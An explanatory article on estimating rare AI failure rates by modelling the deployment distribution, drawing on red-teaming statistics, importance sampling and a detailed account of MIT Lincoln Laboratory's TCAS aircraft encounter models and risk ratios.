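# Estimating rare AI failure rates with models of the deployment distribution

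## Why rare failures cannot simply be counted

An AI system's failure rate is how often it fails per unit of use, such as a mile for a driverless car or a conversation or task for a language model. Developers and regulators want to know this rate before release because the harm from a flaw depends on how often people encounter it. Running the system for a while and counting failures works when they are common, but not when they are rare. Engineers then need a *deployment-distribution model*, which is an explicit description, based on data, of the situations a system encounters in use and how often each occurs. Aviation engineers have used such models since the 1980s, and AI developers have recently begun to use them.

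Most pre-release testing of AI systems does not measure how often failures will occur in public use. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and they often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 chat models and found that a single response counted as a success about 20% of the time under most settings. This rate does not measure how often the public will send such requests. If a new model had the same 20% rate, it would produce one incident a year if people sent it five similar requests a year, and a thousand incidents a day if they sent 5,000 a day.

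Red teaming is still useful because, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, it often serves as an "existence proof" that a failure can happen at all. But other evaluations also reveal little about frequency. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI write that most evaluations give limited evidence about how often failures occur in use, partly because evaluators deliberately choose difficult or adversarial prompts.

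### How many trials counting takes

Estimating a rare failure rate by drawing cases at random from real use and counting the failures takes many trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that *n* trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this chance is 5% if *n* × *p* is about 3. So after *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

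To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs 4.7 million trials instead. The system's true failure rate must also be well below the target for it to have a fair chance of passing. A model that fails once in a million trials would complete three million without a failure only 5% of the time, while one that fails once in ten million would do so about 74% of the time.

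Estimating the rate takes more trials than bounding it. Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018) gives the number needed for a relative error of 10% as roughly 100 divided by the rate, which is 100 million trials for a one-in-a-million failure and 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion failure.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with a deployment that might process billions of queries a day. Testing three thousand examples without seeing a failure gives an upper bound of one in a thousand on the failure rate. At a billion queries a day, that bound allows up to a million failures a day.

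For software that controls physical equipment, counting rare failures can take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a typical requirement for such systems, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. This implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. With 10,000 copies running around the clock, testers would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure. The exception they found is a system that receives one input a month in service but can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, which would need only 16 days of testing. Developers of language models get some of this speed-up by generating responses in parallel. But they also face a problem that Butler and Finelli point out: someone has to decide whether each output was correct, and that can take longer than producing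 it.

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the mix of cases from which the trials came. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, requires test cases that are statistically representative of operational use, and treats reliability as a property of a product in a particular environment. Three million trials without a failure on coding questions therefore put no bound on the failure rate on medical questions. The trials must also be independent, and three million light rewordings of one prompt count as far fewer than three million independent trials. Finding no failures also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long.

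### Frequency times probability

The way around the problem is to split the rate into two factors and estimate each one separately:

> incidents per exposure unit = sum over situations of (how often the situation occurs per unit) × (probability of failure in it)

The *exposure unit* is the "per" in the rate: a flight hour, a mile, an assistant turn (one response from a chat model) or an agent task. Each class of situations with its own frequency and its own failure probability is a *stratum*. Here is the sum for a chat assistant, with invented numbers:

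| Stratum | Turns per million | Probability of failure | Failures per million turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 990,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Borderline medical questions | 9,990 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Deliberate attacks | 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 |
| All turns | 1,000,000 | | 4 |

The red team's 20% is the failure probability for deliberate attacks, which cause half of all failures in this example. If attacks become ten times as common, the total failure rate rises from 4 per million to about 22 per million, even though the model has not changed. A patch that blocked every attack would still leave 2 failures per million.

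Red-team exercises and evaluations estimate the probability of failure only for the strata that someone thought to test. They don't measure how often each stratum occurs in deployment. They also omit any stratum that nobody thought of, which is harder to fix because nothing in the sum over strata shows that one is missing.

Measuring how often a situation occurs separately from how often the model fails in it saves a great deal of work when the situation is rare but failure in it is likely. For example, if a model fails in 20% of attacks, measuring that probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 400 trials. The frequency of attacks can be measured from a log of past use, without running the new model. Splitting the estimate this way does not make it easier to measure a one-in-a-million failure spread evenly across everyday traffic.

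### TCAS and the encounter model

Aviation has the longest experience with this approach, largely through the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) booklet on the system, TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, computes the time to closest approach from their distance and closing speed, and tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when a collision threatens. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) note in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* that flight tests can cover only a few such situations. Engineers therefore use an *encounter model*, a statistical model from which they can sample realistic close approaches between two aircraft. Kochenderfer and colleagues built theirs from about a year of US radar data. Engineers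 run a simulated collision-avoidance system through millions of sampled encounters and count the *near mid-air collisions* (NMACs), in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to the FAA, safety studies estimated that TCAS reduces the number of NMACs to less than a tenth of what it would be otherwise, but also showed that TCAS causes some NMACs that would not have happened without it.

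### Importance sampling

Even with a good model to sample from, most random draws are harmless, and the computing time spent on them is wasted. *Importance sampling* means sampling dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, then weighting each result to correct for this. If *p(x)* is the probability of situation *x* in real use and *q(x)* is the probability that the tester samples it, each failure counts as *p(x)/q(x)* instead of 1. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of trials.

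Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain attack, the model fails on 20% of those, and it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is then 2 in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about one attack and, most likely, no failure. If the tester instead makes half of the 10,000 conversations attacks, each attack gets a weight equal to its true frequency divided by its frequency in the test, or 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 1,000 of the 5,000 attacks succeed, so their weights sum to 0.2, and dividing by 10,000 gives the true rate of 2 in 100,000. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Plain random sampling would need about 55 million conversations to be as precise.

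The method is right on average only if *q(x)* is above zero for every situation in which the system can fail. If the example also included a second situation, present in one conversation in 50,000, in which the model always fails, the true rate would be 4 in 100,000. If the tester's sampling could never produce that situation, the estimate would stay at 2 in 100,000, and the standard error would stay small, giving no warning of the mistake. Sampling the situation very rarely is hardly better. If it turns up once per million trials, about 99 runs in 100 will miss it and give an estimate of half the true rate. The remaining run will include it with a weight of 20 and give an estimate roughly fifty times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

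Owen shows how easily one sample can dominate an importance sampling estimate, using a simulated software project of ten tasks whose durations vary at random. To estimate how often the project takes more than 70 days, Owen ran 10,000 plain simulations, and 2 of them overran. Owen's first importance sampler stretched all ten tasks fourfold, and one sample out of 10,000 received 43% of the total weight. Owen then stretched only the four tasks that determine the finishing date and drew 200,000 samples. This gave a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, with about 1,200 times less variance than plain sampling. The estimate from the plain simulations had been about six times too high.

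Drawing a fixed share of the samples from *p* is a partial safeguard. If a tenth of the samples come from *p*, no weight can exceed 10. This limits the damage from a badly chosen *q*, but it does little to find unknown failures. In the example above, a thousand draws from *p* would have only about a 2% chance of including the one-in-50,000 situation.

Importance sampling also requires *p(x)*, the numerator of the weight. When the randomness is in a language model's own output, *p* is available because the model computes a probability for each piece of text it generates. The hard part there is *q*, which typically has to be learned separately, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. For the situations that users bring to the model, *p* is unknown until someone builds a deployment-distribution model. For example,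 a tester who oversamples attacks needs fewer trials but still has to know how common attacks are in deployment.

### Settling the unit and the failure first

Multiplying a frequency by a failure probability gives a meaningful rate only if both refer to the same unit and the same event, so an analyst has to define the unit and the event before estimating anything. Littlewood cites two software requirements: one failure in 1,000 demands for the reactor protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for aircraft flight control. These numbers differ by a factor of a million, but they are in different units. If the reactor protection system were needed once a year, one failure in 1,000 demands would be about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is only about 100 times the aircraft limit.

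A language model's failure rate also depends on the unit counted. Williams and colleagues count failures per sampled assistant turn. If an agent task takes 200 turns and each turn fails independently with probability 1 in 100,000, about one task in 500 contains a failure. In red teaming, the unit may be a single try or a series of tries at one goal. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries.

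Even a rate per flight hour depends on how encounters are counted. Kochenderfer and colleagues report about 1,600 encounters a day in 2007–08 involving at least one aircraft under air traffic control, and about 124,000 flight hours a day in 2006. That is very roughly one encounter every 78 flight hours. Each encounter involves two aircraft, so the average aircraft has one about every 39 hours. Combining the encounter frequency from one way of counting with the failure probability from the other gives a failure rate that is wrong by a factor of two.

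A computer can identify a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from two aircraft positions. For language models, a *grader*, which can be a person or a model, decides whether an output counts as a failure, and its mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the grader wrongly flags one in a thousand acceptable outputs. The measured rate will be about one in a thousand, and nearly all the flagged outputs will be false alarms. Loosening or tightening the definition of failure after seeing the outputs can shift the result just as badly. Williams and colleagues therefore freeze the grader's instructions for each type of misbehaviour before they make a forecast, and run the same grader on real traffic after release.

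## Building an encounter model from radar tracks

Importance sampling requires *p(x)*, the frequency of each situation in real use. Aviation engineers estimate it from radar records, which show how often aircraft meet head-on, how often one is climbing when they meet, and how closely they pass. The best-documented models come from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the US government. In 2006 the FAA, the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security asked the laboratory for new models for testing TCAS and later collision-avoidance systems, including systems for uncrewed aircraft.

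### Earlier models

Kochenderfer and colleagues trace encounter models back to 1984, when MITRE, a US research organisation, built one from 1,683 encounters at 12 radar sites. It covered only vertical motion, because MITRE wanted to study the altitude changes that TCAS orders. The International Civil Aviation Organization and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body, later built models that included horizontal motion, one of them from 2,387 encounters at 6 radar sites.

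Aircraft in these later models could still make only one manoeuvre in each dimension. They could level off from a climb, for example, but could not then start to descend. The Lincoln researchers found from radar tracks that aircraft often manoeuvred several times in one encounter. Collision-avoidance systems have trouble following such aircraft because the systems' trackers lag, so the older models left out some of the hardest cases.

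Lincoln's model of aircraft under air traffic control used about 130 radars and 411,867 encounters. The encounter count comes from the project report by Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*. The team's journal article gives a higher figure, 427,367, as does the report in a few places. That figure is probably an earlier tally, since the report's filter counts and its table of airspace classes both add up to 411,867.

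### Why the researchers did not replay recorded encounters

Near mid-air collisions are so rare that even nine months of national radar data contain too few for engineers to test a system by replaying real encounters. The Lincoln model describes an encounter with 16 variables. Dividing each variable into a few ranges gives about 450 billion possible combinations, and the recorded encounters cover fewer than one in a million of them.

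The model therefore has to generate encounters that nobody recorded, for example by combining the approach angle of one recorded encounter with the descent of another. How realistic they are depends on how well the model captures which features occur together. If it drew climb rates and turn rates independently, it would produce too many aircraft that climb steeply and turn sharply at the same time.

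### Correlated and uncorrelated encounters

In a *correlated* encounter, both aircraft carry transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. A controller may have told one of them to turn or climb, so their movements may be related. In an *uncorrelated* encounter, a controller is unlikely to step in, either because one aircraft has no transponder or because both are flying by sight without air traffic services. The researchers assume that these aircraft come close to each other by chance. They can usually tell the two kinds apart by transponder code, because US pilots who are not receiving air traffic services transmit 1200, while others transmit a code assigned by a controller.

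Assuming that aircraft meet by chance greatly reduces the data needed. The researchers had to find pairs of aircraft that had actually come close to each other to build the correlated model, but for the uncorrelated model they needed only recordings of single aircraft, which a computer could then pair at random. *Preliminary Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Kuchar and colleagues, 2008) used a single week of data, containing 78,000 flight hours. Its simulation places the second aircraft at a random point on the surface of an imaginary cylinder around the first, and keeps the pair only if the second aircraft is moving into the cylinder. The assumption is weakest where pilots follow a common route, such as the landing circuit at a small airfield.

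### From radar reports to encounters

The radar data came from a US Air Force squadron in Utah that receives live feeds from civil and military radars across the country. Each radar reports an aircraft's position every 5 to 12 seconds, along with the altitude and code that its transponder sends. A tracking program joins one radar's successive reports of an aircraft into a track. A fusion program then merges tracks of the same aircraft from different radars. Mistakes in merging can create false encounters, because one aircraft that appears twice in the data will look like two aircraft flying dangerously close together.

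Another program searched the tracks for pairs of aircraft on course to come close. Its main test approximates the rule by which TCAS declares a threat. A pair of aircraft counts as an encounter if it meets both of these conditions at once:

> horizontal: *r* ≤ *D*, or (*r* − *D*) / closing speed ≤ *T*
>
> vertical: *a* ≤ *Z*, or *a* / vertical closing speed ≤ *T*

Here *r* is the horizontal distance between the aircraft and *a* is their difference in altitude. The limits *D*, *Z* and *T* grow with altitude, from 0.35 nautical miles, 750 feet and 20 seconds in the lowest band to 1.5 nautical miles, 850 feet and 40 seconds in the highest. The researchers made the test looser than the TCAS rule to avoid missing encounters in which TCAS might act. Most of the encounters the test finds would end safely without any avoidance system, but engineers still need to simulate them because TCAS itself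 sometimes causes an NMAC.

Kochenderfer and colleagues report how many encounters remained after each stage of filtering:

| Stage | Encounters left |
|---|---|
| Coarse search for nearby pairs | 5,156,995 |
| TCAS-like test and data-quality checks | 943,386 |
| Removing pairs in which both aircraft transmit 1200 | 599,794 |
| Removing special-use airspace (51,984), formation flights (125,003) and parallel runway approaches (10,940) | 411,867 |

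To check the filter, the researchers used 52 days of data from a radar that also receives TCAS alerts. The filter found 20 of the 23 alerts for which they had the positions of both aircraft.

Much of the filtering depends on judging what should count as an encounter. Pilots in formation fly close together on purpose, so the researchers removed those pairs, which were about a fifth of the pairs left at that stage. Keeping them would have raised the encounter rate and put many aircraft flying side by side into the model.

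The radar data also have weaknesses that filtering cannot fix. Radars miss many low-flying aircraft far from a sensor, especially in the western United States. Nearly half of the recorded encounters were in the lowest altitude layer, between 1,000 and 3,000 feet above the ground, and the true share may be higher. Some of the recorded pilots may also have been following TCAS instructions, whereas the model should describe how aircraft fly without them. The researchers could not identify these pilots from the radar data. They expected the resulting bias to be small because US pilots seemed to follow TCAS instructions relatively rarely, but they did not estimate its size.

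### Variables and bins

The researchers next removed implausible readings, such as ground speeds above 800 knots. They smoothed the tracks and filled in the gaps between radar reports to get one position per second. From these tracks they extracted the 16 variables:

- the altitude layer and the class of airspace
- for each aircraft, its category (whether it transmits 1200), airspeed, acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate
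- at the moment of closest approach, the angle between the two headings, whether the second aircraft is in front of or behind the first, and the horizontal and vertical distances between them

Leaving out a relevant variable hides real differences between encounters, while adding an irrelevant one leaves less data for each combination of values. The team included airspace class, for instance, because aircraft are more likely to be climbing or descending around airports. They left out location, so a sampled encounter has an altitude and an airspace class but is not near any particular city.

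To count how often each value occurs, the researchers divided the continuous variables into ranges, or *bins*. This step, called quantization, loses some detail. In the correlated model, one bin for vertical rate runs from −400 to 400 feet per minute, and the simulation sets every vertical rate in that bin to zero. The model therefore leaves out slow climbs, even though an aircraft climbing at 300 feet per minute gains 200 feet in 40 seconds, twice the vertical limit for an NMAC. This changes the flight paths that TCAS has to track before the closest approach, but not how close the aircraft come without avoidance, because the model draws the distance at closest approach separately.

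With the bins fixed, the researchers counted encounters to fill in *conditional probability tables*, which give the probability of each value of a variable under given conditions. For example, of the 197,960 encounters in the lowest altitude layer, 22,504 were in class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports, so the probability of class B in that layer is about 11%.

### The Markov assumption and the dynamic Bayesian network

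Vertical rate and turn rate can change every second during an encounter, so the model needs a rule for how they change. The researchers adopted the *Markov assumption*, under which the probabilities for the next second depend only on the present state. This allows an aircraft to manoeuvre any number of times, but it also makes an aircraft that has been turning for 30 seconds as likely to stop as one that started a second ago. Real pilots often turn until they reach a chosen heading, so the model may produce too many very short and very long turns.

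Even under the Markov assumption, a table giving the probability of moving from every possible state to every other would need hundreds of millions of entries. A *Bayesian network* needs far fewer, because it specifies which variables depend directly on which others, and the table for each variable covers only the variables it depends on directly. In a *dynamic Bayesian network*, some variables in the next second depend on variables in the present one. In the uncorrelated model, for example, an aircraft's next vertical rate depends on its present vertical rate, the airspace class and the altitude layer, but not directly on its airspeed.

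Each Lincoln model has two networks. The initial network describes the start of an encounter and, in the correlated model, the closest approach. The transition network describes how the motion changes from one second to the next.

### How the Bayesian score chose 9,296 parameters

Designers of earlier models chose the dependencies largely by engineering judgement. The Lincoln researchers instead compared networks by their *Bayesian score*, which is the logarithm of the probability of a network given the radar data, up to a constant. One way to understand the score is to imagine the network predicting the data one observation at a time, using only what it has learned so far. Each prediction uses this formula:

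> probability of an outcome = (1 + times it has followed these conditions) / (number of possible outcomes + times these conditions have occurred)

The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole dataset. A network with too few arrows predicts badly because it leaves out useful information. Adding too many arrows divides the data among so many conditions that most have very few examples to learn from.

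Kochenderfer and colleagues list eight candidates for the transition network of the uncorrelated model. These are the best of them and the two extremes:

| Network | Arrows | Parameters | Bayesian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | 0 | 16 | −180,576,482 |
| Chosen | 11 | 9,296 | −13,243,212 |
| Fully connected | 21 | 7,651,840 | −13,942,906 |

The transition network predicts acceleration, which has 5 bins, and vertical rate and turn rate, which have 7 each. In the unconnected network, each variable needs one fewer parameter than it has bins, because its probabilities must add up to one. The total is therefore 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 parameters.

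In the fully connected network, the next motion depends on all the present variables. The 4 airspace classes, 4 altitude layers, 8 airspeed bins and 5 × 7 × 7 combinations of present motion make 31,360 possible conditions. Each condition requires probabilities for 245 combinations of next values, which takes 244 parameters because the probabilities sum to 1. The network therefore has 31,360 × 244 = 7,651,840 parameters.

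In the chosen network, the table for the next vertical rate covers 4 × 4 × 7 = 112 conditions and has 672 parameters. The next turn rate depends on airspace class, altitude layer, the current turn rate and the next vertical rate, so its table covers 784 conditions and has 4,704 parameters. The acceleration table has the remaining 3,920.

The dataset contained about 97 million one-second samples. Dividing each network's score by that number gives a per-second average, which can be converted to the geometric mean of the probabilities the network assigned to the motion that actually followed. This was about 16% for the unconnected network, 86.6% for the fully connected network and 87.2% for the chosen one. Over 97 million samples, the small difference between the last two adds up to about 700,000 on the logarithmic scale, which is overwhelming evidence for the chosen, smaller network.

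There are too many possible networks to score them all, so the chosen network is only the best of those the researchers tried. *Due Regard Encounter Model Version 1.0* (Griffith, Edwards and colleagues, 2013) describes a common search method, which starts with a fully connected network, removes one arrow at a time, and stops when every further removal lowers the score. The score gives equal weight to every second of flight. Nearly all of those seconds are routine, so a network can score well and still describe unusual manoeuvres poorly.

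### Sampling new encounters

To generate a correlated encounter, a program draws an altitude layer, then an airspace class using the probabilities for that layer, and so on through all 16 variables. It then uses the transition tables to draw the vertical rate and turn rate of both aircraft for each second from 40 seconds before the closest approach to 10 seconds after it. In the lowest altitude layer, aircraft in level flight were still level a second later in 99.66% of observations, so a level aircraft in that layer of the model has about a 15% chance of starting to climb or descend during the 50-second encounter. Finally, the program shifts and rotates the two flight paths so that the aircraft pass each other at the distance and angle it drew.

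The program adds one to every count in the tables so that no combination has a probability of zero. This lets the model generate combinations that are missing from the data, but some of them are implausible. In the lowest layer, every recorded aircraft descending faster than 3,000 feet per minute was in the same vertical-rate bin or the next one a second later. The added counts give such an aircraft about a 1 in 900 chance each second of switching to one of the seven other bins, which include steep climbs. The effect is negligible for level flight, where the counts are in the millions.

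In the correlated model's transition network, no arrow connects one aircraft's motion to the other's. The model relates how the two aircraft start and how they pass, but between those moments each aircraft's vertical rate and turn rate change independently of the other's. The model therefore can't directly represent a controller telling one pilot to climb because the other aircraft has just begun to descend.

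To test the model's realism, Kochenderfer and colleagues compared 10,000 sampled encounters with the radar data on features not built into the model. The two aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46% of real encounters and 11.42% of sampled ones. In 0.34% of real encounters and 0.56% of sampled ones, the aircraft were already very close 40 seconds before their closest approach. The researchers concluded that the model was realistic, but both differences are about three times what chance would explain in a sample of 10,000, and the sampled rate of these slow-closing encounters is about 65% too high. Both features affect how well TCAS works, so an error in how often they occur can make a safety estimate wrong.

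### Stand-in data for aircraft without transponders

Radar gives only the horizontal position of an aircraft without a transponder, not its altitude or identity, and the reports are hard to separate from clutter. The researchers therefore used aircraft transmitting transponder code 1200 as stand-ins. These are mostly small private aircraft that fly low and manoeuvre often, as many aircraft without transponders do. The team later compared the stand-ins with radar tracks of aircraft without transponders, and according to the *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0*, the comparison supported using them for conventional aircraft. It could not directly confirm the stand-ins' climb and descent rates, because those radar tracks contain no altitudes.

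Gliders and balloons fly too differently for these stand-ins to work. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) cites an FAA study which found that more than 85% of gliders and 95% of lighter-than-air craft carry no transponder. Kochenderfer and colleagues used satellite-navigation tracks posted online to build a separate model for each type of aircraft. People who post their flights may not fly like those who don't. The tracks also don't show how many gliders or balloons are in the air at a given time, and the team treats that number as unknown. An engineer can use these models to estimate how often an avoidance system fails when it meets a glider, but needs another source for how often such meetings happen.

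### Later models

*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) used the correlated model to assess a new version of TCAS. Lincoln researchers also extended the method to airspace that radar does not reach. The model by Griffith and colleagues covers uncrewed aircraft flying over the ocean outside normal air traffic procedures. They built it from 10,579 hours of flight data in which each aircraft's position was updated only once a minute. To check that this was often enough, they built one model from these data and another from radar for the same region, and found the two statistically similar. They had no usable data on oceanic encounters with aircraft flying by sight or without transponders, so they advised engineers to rely on their best assumptions and on data from similar models for those cases.

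Small drones are harder to model because the 2008 radar data contain almost no uncrewed aircraft. The correlated model may suit a large drone that follows a flight plan and obeys controllers as a crewed aircraft would, although the model's turn and climb rates would probably need adjusting. It does not suit small drones that fly below 1,000 feet, where the researchers discarded all encounters. In *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling*, Weinert, Edwards and colleagues describe building flight models for small drones using open-source data.

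Lincoln Laboratory has published the probability tables for its 2008 models, so other engineers can sample encounters from them. The *Airspace Encounter Models Overview* introduces open GitHub repositories that the maintainers intend to eventually replace the laboratory's own site. As of 2019, some of the models' content had not yet been moved to the repositories.

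## Turning simulated encounters into a near-collision rate

To estimate how many near mid-air collisions (NMACs) TCAS would prevent, engineers simulate each sampled encounter with and without TCAS and compare the outcomes. Espindle and colleagues did this in 2009 for version 7.1 of TCAS, a proposed replacement for version 7.0. The new version corrected a fault in how TCAS reverses its instructions, and it introduced the spoken instruction "Level off, level off" to replace one that some pilots had misunderstood.

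### Simulating the encounters

Espindle and colleagues sampled 500,000 encounters from Lincoln Laboratory's correlated model. Their simulator ran TCAS code from Honeywell, one of the system's manufacturers, and they checked its behaviour against several hundred standard test scenarios. Both aircraft follow their sampled flight paths until TCAS gives an instruction. The "standard" pilot then waits five seconds and accelerates up or down at 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches the instructed climb or descent rate. The "no response" pilot ignores TCAS and stays on the sampled path.

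The researchers ran the same 500,000 encounters under several conditions: both aircraft had TCAS and both pilots followed it, both had TCAS but one pilot ignored it, or only one aircraft had TCAS. Because the encounters were the same each time, any difference in the results came from the equipment or the pilots, not from chance differences in which encounters were sampled.

The simulation also allows for errors in altitude, because altimeters are slightly inaccurate and transponders report altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet. Including these errors raised the probability of an NMAC without TCAS from about 0.0030 per encounter to between 0.0031 and 0.0032.

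### Why engineers count NMACs instead of collisions

Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, explain that aircraft within the NMAC limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically miss each other only by luck. The usual estimate is that about one NMAC in ten would be a collision, though Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the chance below one in ten. Counting NMACs also simplifies the simulation because, as Katz and colleagues point out, engineers can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape.

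A rough calculation gives a figure of this size. Seen from the front, the NMAC zone around an aircraft is 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet high. Suppose two aircraft meet head-on and each is a solid box 100 feet wide and 20 feet high. They collide if their centres pass within 100 feet of each other horizontally and 20 feet vertically, so the collision area is 200 feet wide and 40 feet high. That is 4% of the zone, so if all positions in the zone are equally likely, 4% of NMACs are collisions. For a small drone and a light aircraft, the share would be well under 1%, which helps explain why researchers have proposed smaller NMAC zones for small drones.

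### The risk ratio

Engineers can simulate each encounter with and without TCAS, then sort the NMACs into three groups. An NMAC is *resolved* if it happens only without TCAS, *unresolved* if it happens in both runs, and *induced* if it happens only with TCAS. Zeitlin and colleagues warn against blaming TCAS for every induced NMAC. Sometimes TCAS has increased the distance between the aircraft, but altimeter errors still leave some probability of an NMAC.

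The *risk ratio* is the probability of an NMAC with TCAS divided by the probability without it, over the same encounters:

> risk ratio = (unresolved + induced) / (resolved + unresolved)

A ratio of 10% means that TCAS cuts the number of NMACs to a tenth. Espindle and colleagues obtained these results:

| Condition | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 | Unresolved part (7.1) | Induced part (7.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
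| Both pilots follow TCAS | 1.61% | 1.59% | 1.28% | 0.31% |
| One pilot ignores TCAS | 9.85% | 9.61% | 5.34% | 4.27% |
| Other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.45% | 12.29% | | |

The pilots' behaviour affects the risk ratio far more than the software version does. When one pilot ignores TCAS, the ratio is about six times as high, and its induced part about 14 times as high. Nearly half of the NMACs that remain then would not have happened without TCAS.

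The upgrade changed the ratios only slightly because most encounters ended with the same miss distance under both versions. The researchers compared the two versions encounter by encounter to see whether the upgrade had also caused new failures. When both pilots followed TCAS, version 7.1 prevented 11.8 NMACs per billion flight hours that happened under version 7.0, and caused 0.67 per billion that version 7.0 would have avoided. When the other aircraft had no TCAS, version 7.1 prevented 105 per billion and caused 1.6.

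### Converting the ratio into a rate

A risk ratio does not show how often NMACs happen. For that, engineers also need the frequency of encounters and the probability of an NMAC in an encounter without TCAS:

> NMACs per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × NMACs per encounter without TCAS × risk ratio

Espindle and colleagues counted 393,077 encounters in about 24 million flight hours of radar data, or 0.0163 per flight hour, which is one every 61 hours. The rougher figure of one every 78 hours came from a separate 2006 estimate of daily flight hours. Multiplying 0.0163 by 0.0030 gives about 49 NMACs per million flight hours without TCAS. If both aircraft in every encounter have version 7.1 and both pilots follow it, multiplying that rate by 1.59% gives about 0.78 NMACs per million flight hours. If one NMAC in ten is a collision, that is one collision every 13 million flight hours.

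The same calculation for the other conditions gives:

| Condition in every encounter | NMACs per million flight hours | Collisions per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| No TCAS | 49 | 4.9 |
| Version 7.1, both pilots follow it | 0.78 | 0.078 |
| Version 7.1, one pilot ignores it | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| Version 7.1 on one aircraft only | 6.0 | 0.60 |

Espindle and colleagues report rates a few per cent higher because they include the altitude errors. All these rates are the number of NMACs divided by the total hours flown by all aircraft. Each NMAC involves two aircraft, so the average aircraft's own rate is about twice as high.

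The figure of 0.0030 is probably a little too high, since the probability of an NMAC in the recorded encounters was about 0.0026. The simulated aircraft sometimes manoeuvre closer together shortly before or after their intended closest approach, which adds a few NMACs. Espindle and colleagues say this does not affect the validity of the risk ratios. But it does raise the estimated rate without TCAS, which is 4.9 NMACs per 100,000 flight hours with the simulated figure and 4.2 with the recorded one.

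### When to use the ratio and when to use a rate

The risk ratio is the right measure for comparing two versions of TCAS over the same encounters, or for judging how much an aircraft would gain from having TCAS. It doesn't require an estimate of how often encounters happen.

But the risk ratio depends on how dangerous the encounters would be without TCAS, so it can mislead engineers who compare different airspaces. Suppose one airspace would have 100 NMACs per million flight hours without TCAS, and TCAS leaves 5 of them unresolved and induces 5 more. The risk ratio is 10%. A second airspace would have only 20 without TCAS, and TCAS leaves 1 unresolved and again induces 5. The risk ratio there is 30%, although TCAS induces as many NMACs per flight hour as in the first airspace.

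The *induced risk rate*, the number of induced NMACs per flight hour, avoids this problem and is the better measure of how much new danger TCAS creates. For version 7.1, Espindle and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.157 per million flight hours when both pilots follow TCAS and 2.16 per million when one ignores TCAS.

However, any rate per flight hour depends on an estimate of how often dangerous encounters happen, and such estimates can differ enormously. Zeitlin and colleagues assumed 0.3 NMACs per million flight hours without TCAS. The Lincoln model gives 49 per million, which is about 160 times higher. Differences between US and European traffic explain only part of this gap, because the figures that Espindle and colleagues quote for the European encounter model still imply 6.4 per million. Because of this gap, the lowest induced risk rate that Zeitlin and colleagues report is about a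 hundredth of the rate for version 7.1 with both pilots following TCAS.

An airspace can have a lower risk ratio than another and still have a higher NMAC rate. For TCAS version 7.0 against an aircraft without TCAS, the risk ratio is 23.1% in the European model and 12.45% in the US one, so TCAS seems to work better in the United States. But encounters are seven times as frequent there, so the US rate is about 6.1 NMACs per million flight hours, roughly four times the European rate of 1.5.

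### What the calculation assumes

Each row of the rate table assumes that every encounter is of one kind. Real airspace contains a mixture, so an overall estimate has to weight the conditions by how common they are. Suppose all aircraft have version 7.1 and each pilot independently follows it 80% of the time. Both pilots then follow it in 64% of encounters, one does in 32%, and neither does in 4%, where TCAS has no effect and the risk ratio is 100%. The overall risk ratio is

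> 0.64 × 1.59% + 0.32 × 9.61% + 0.04 × 100% ≈ 8.1%

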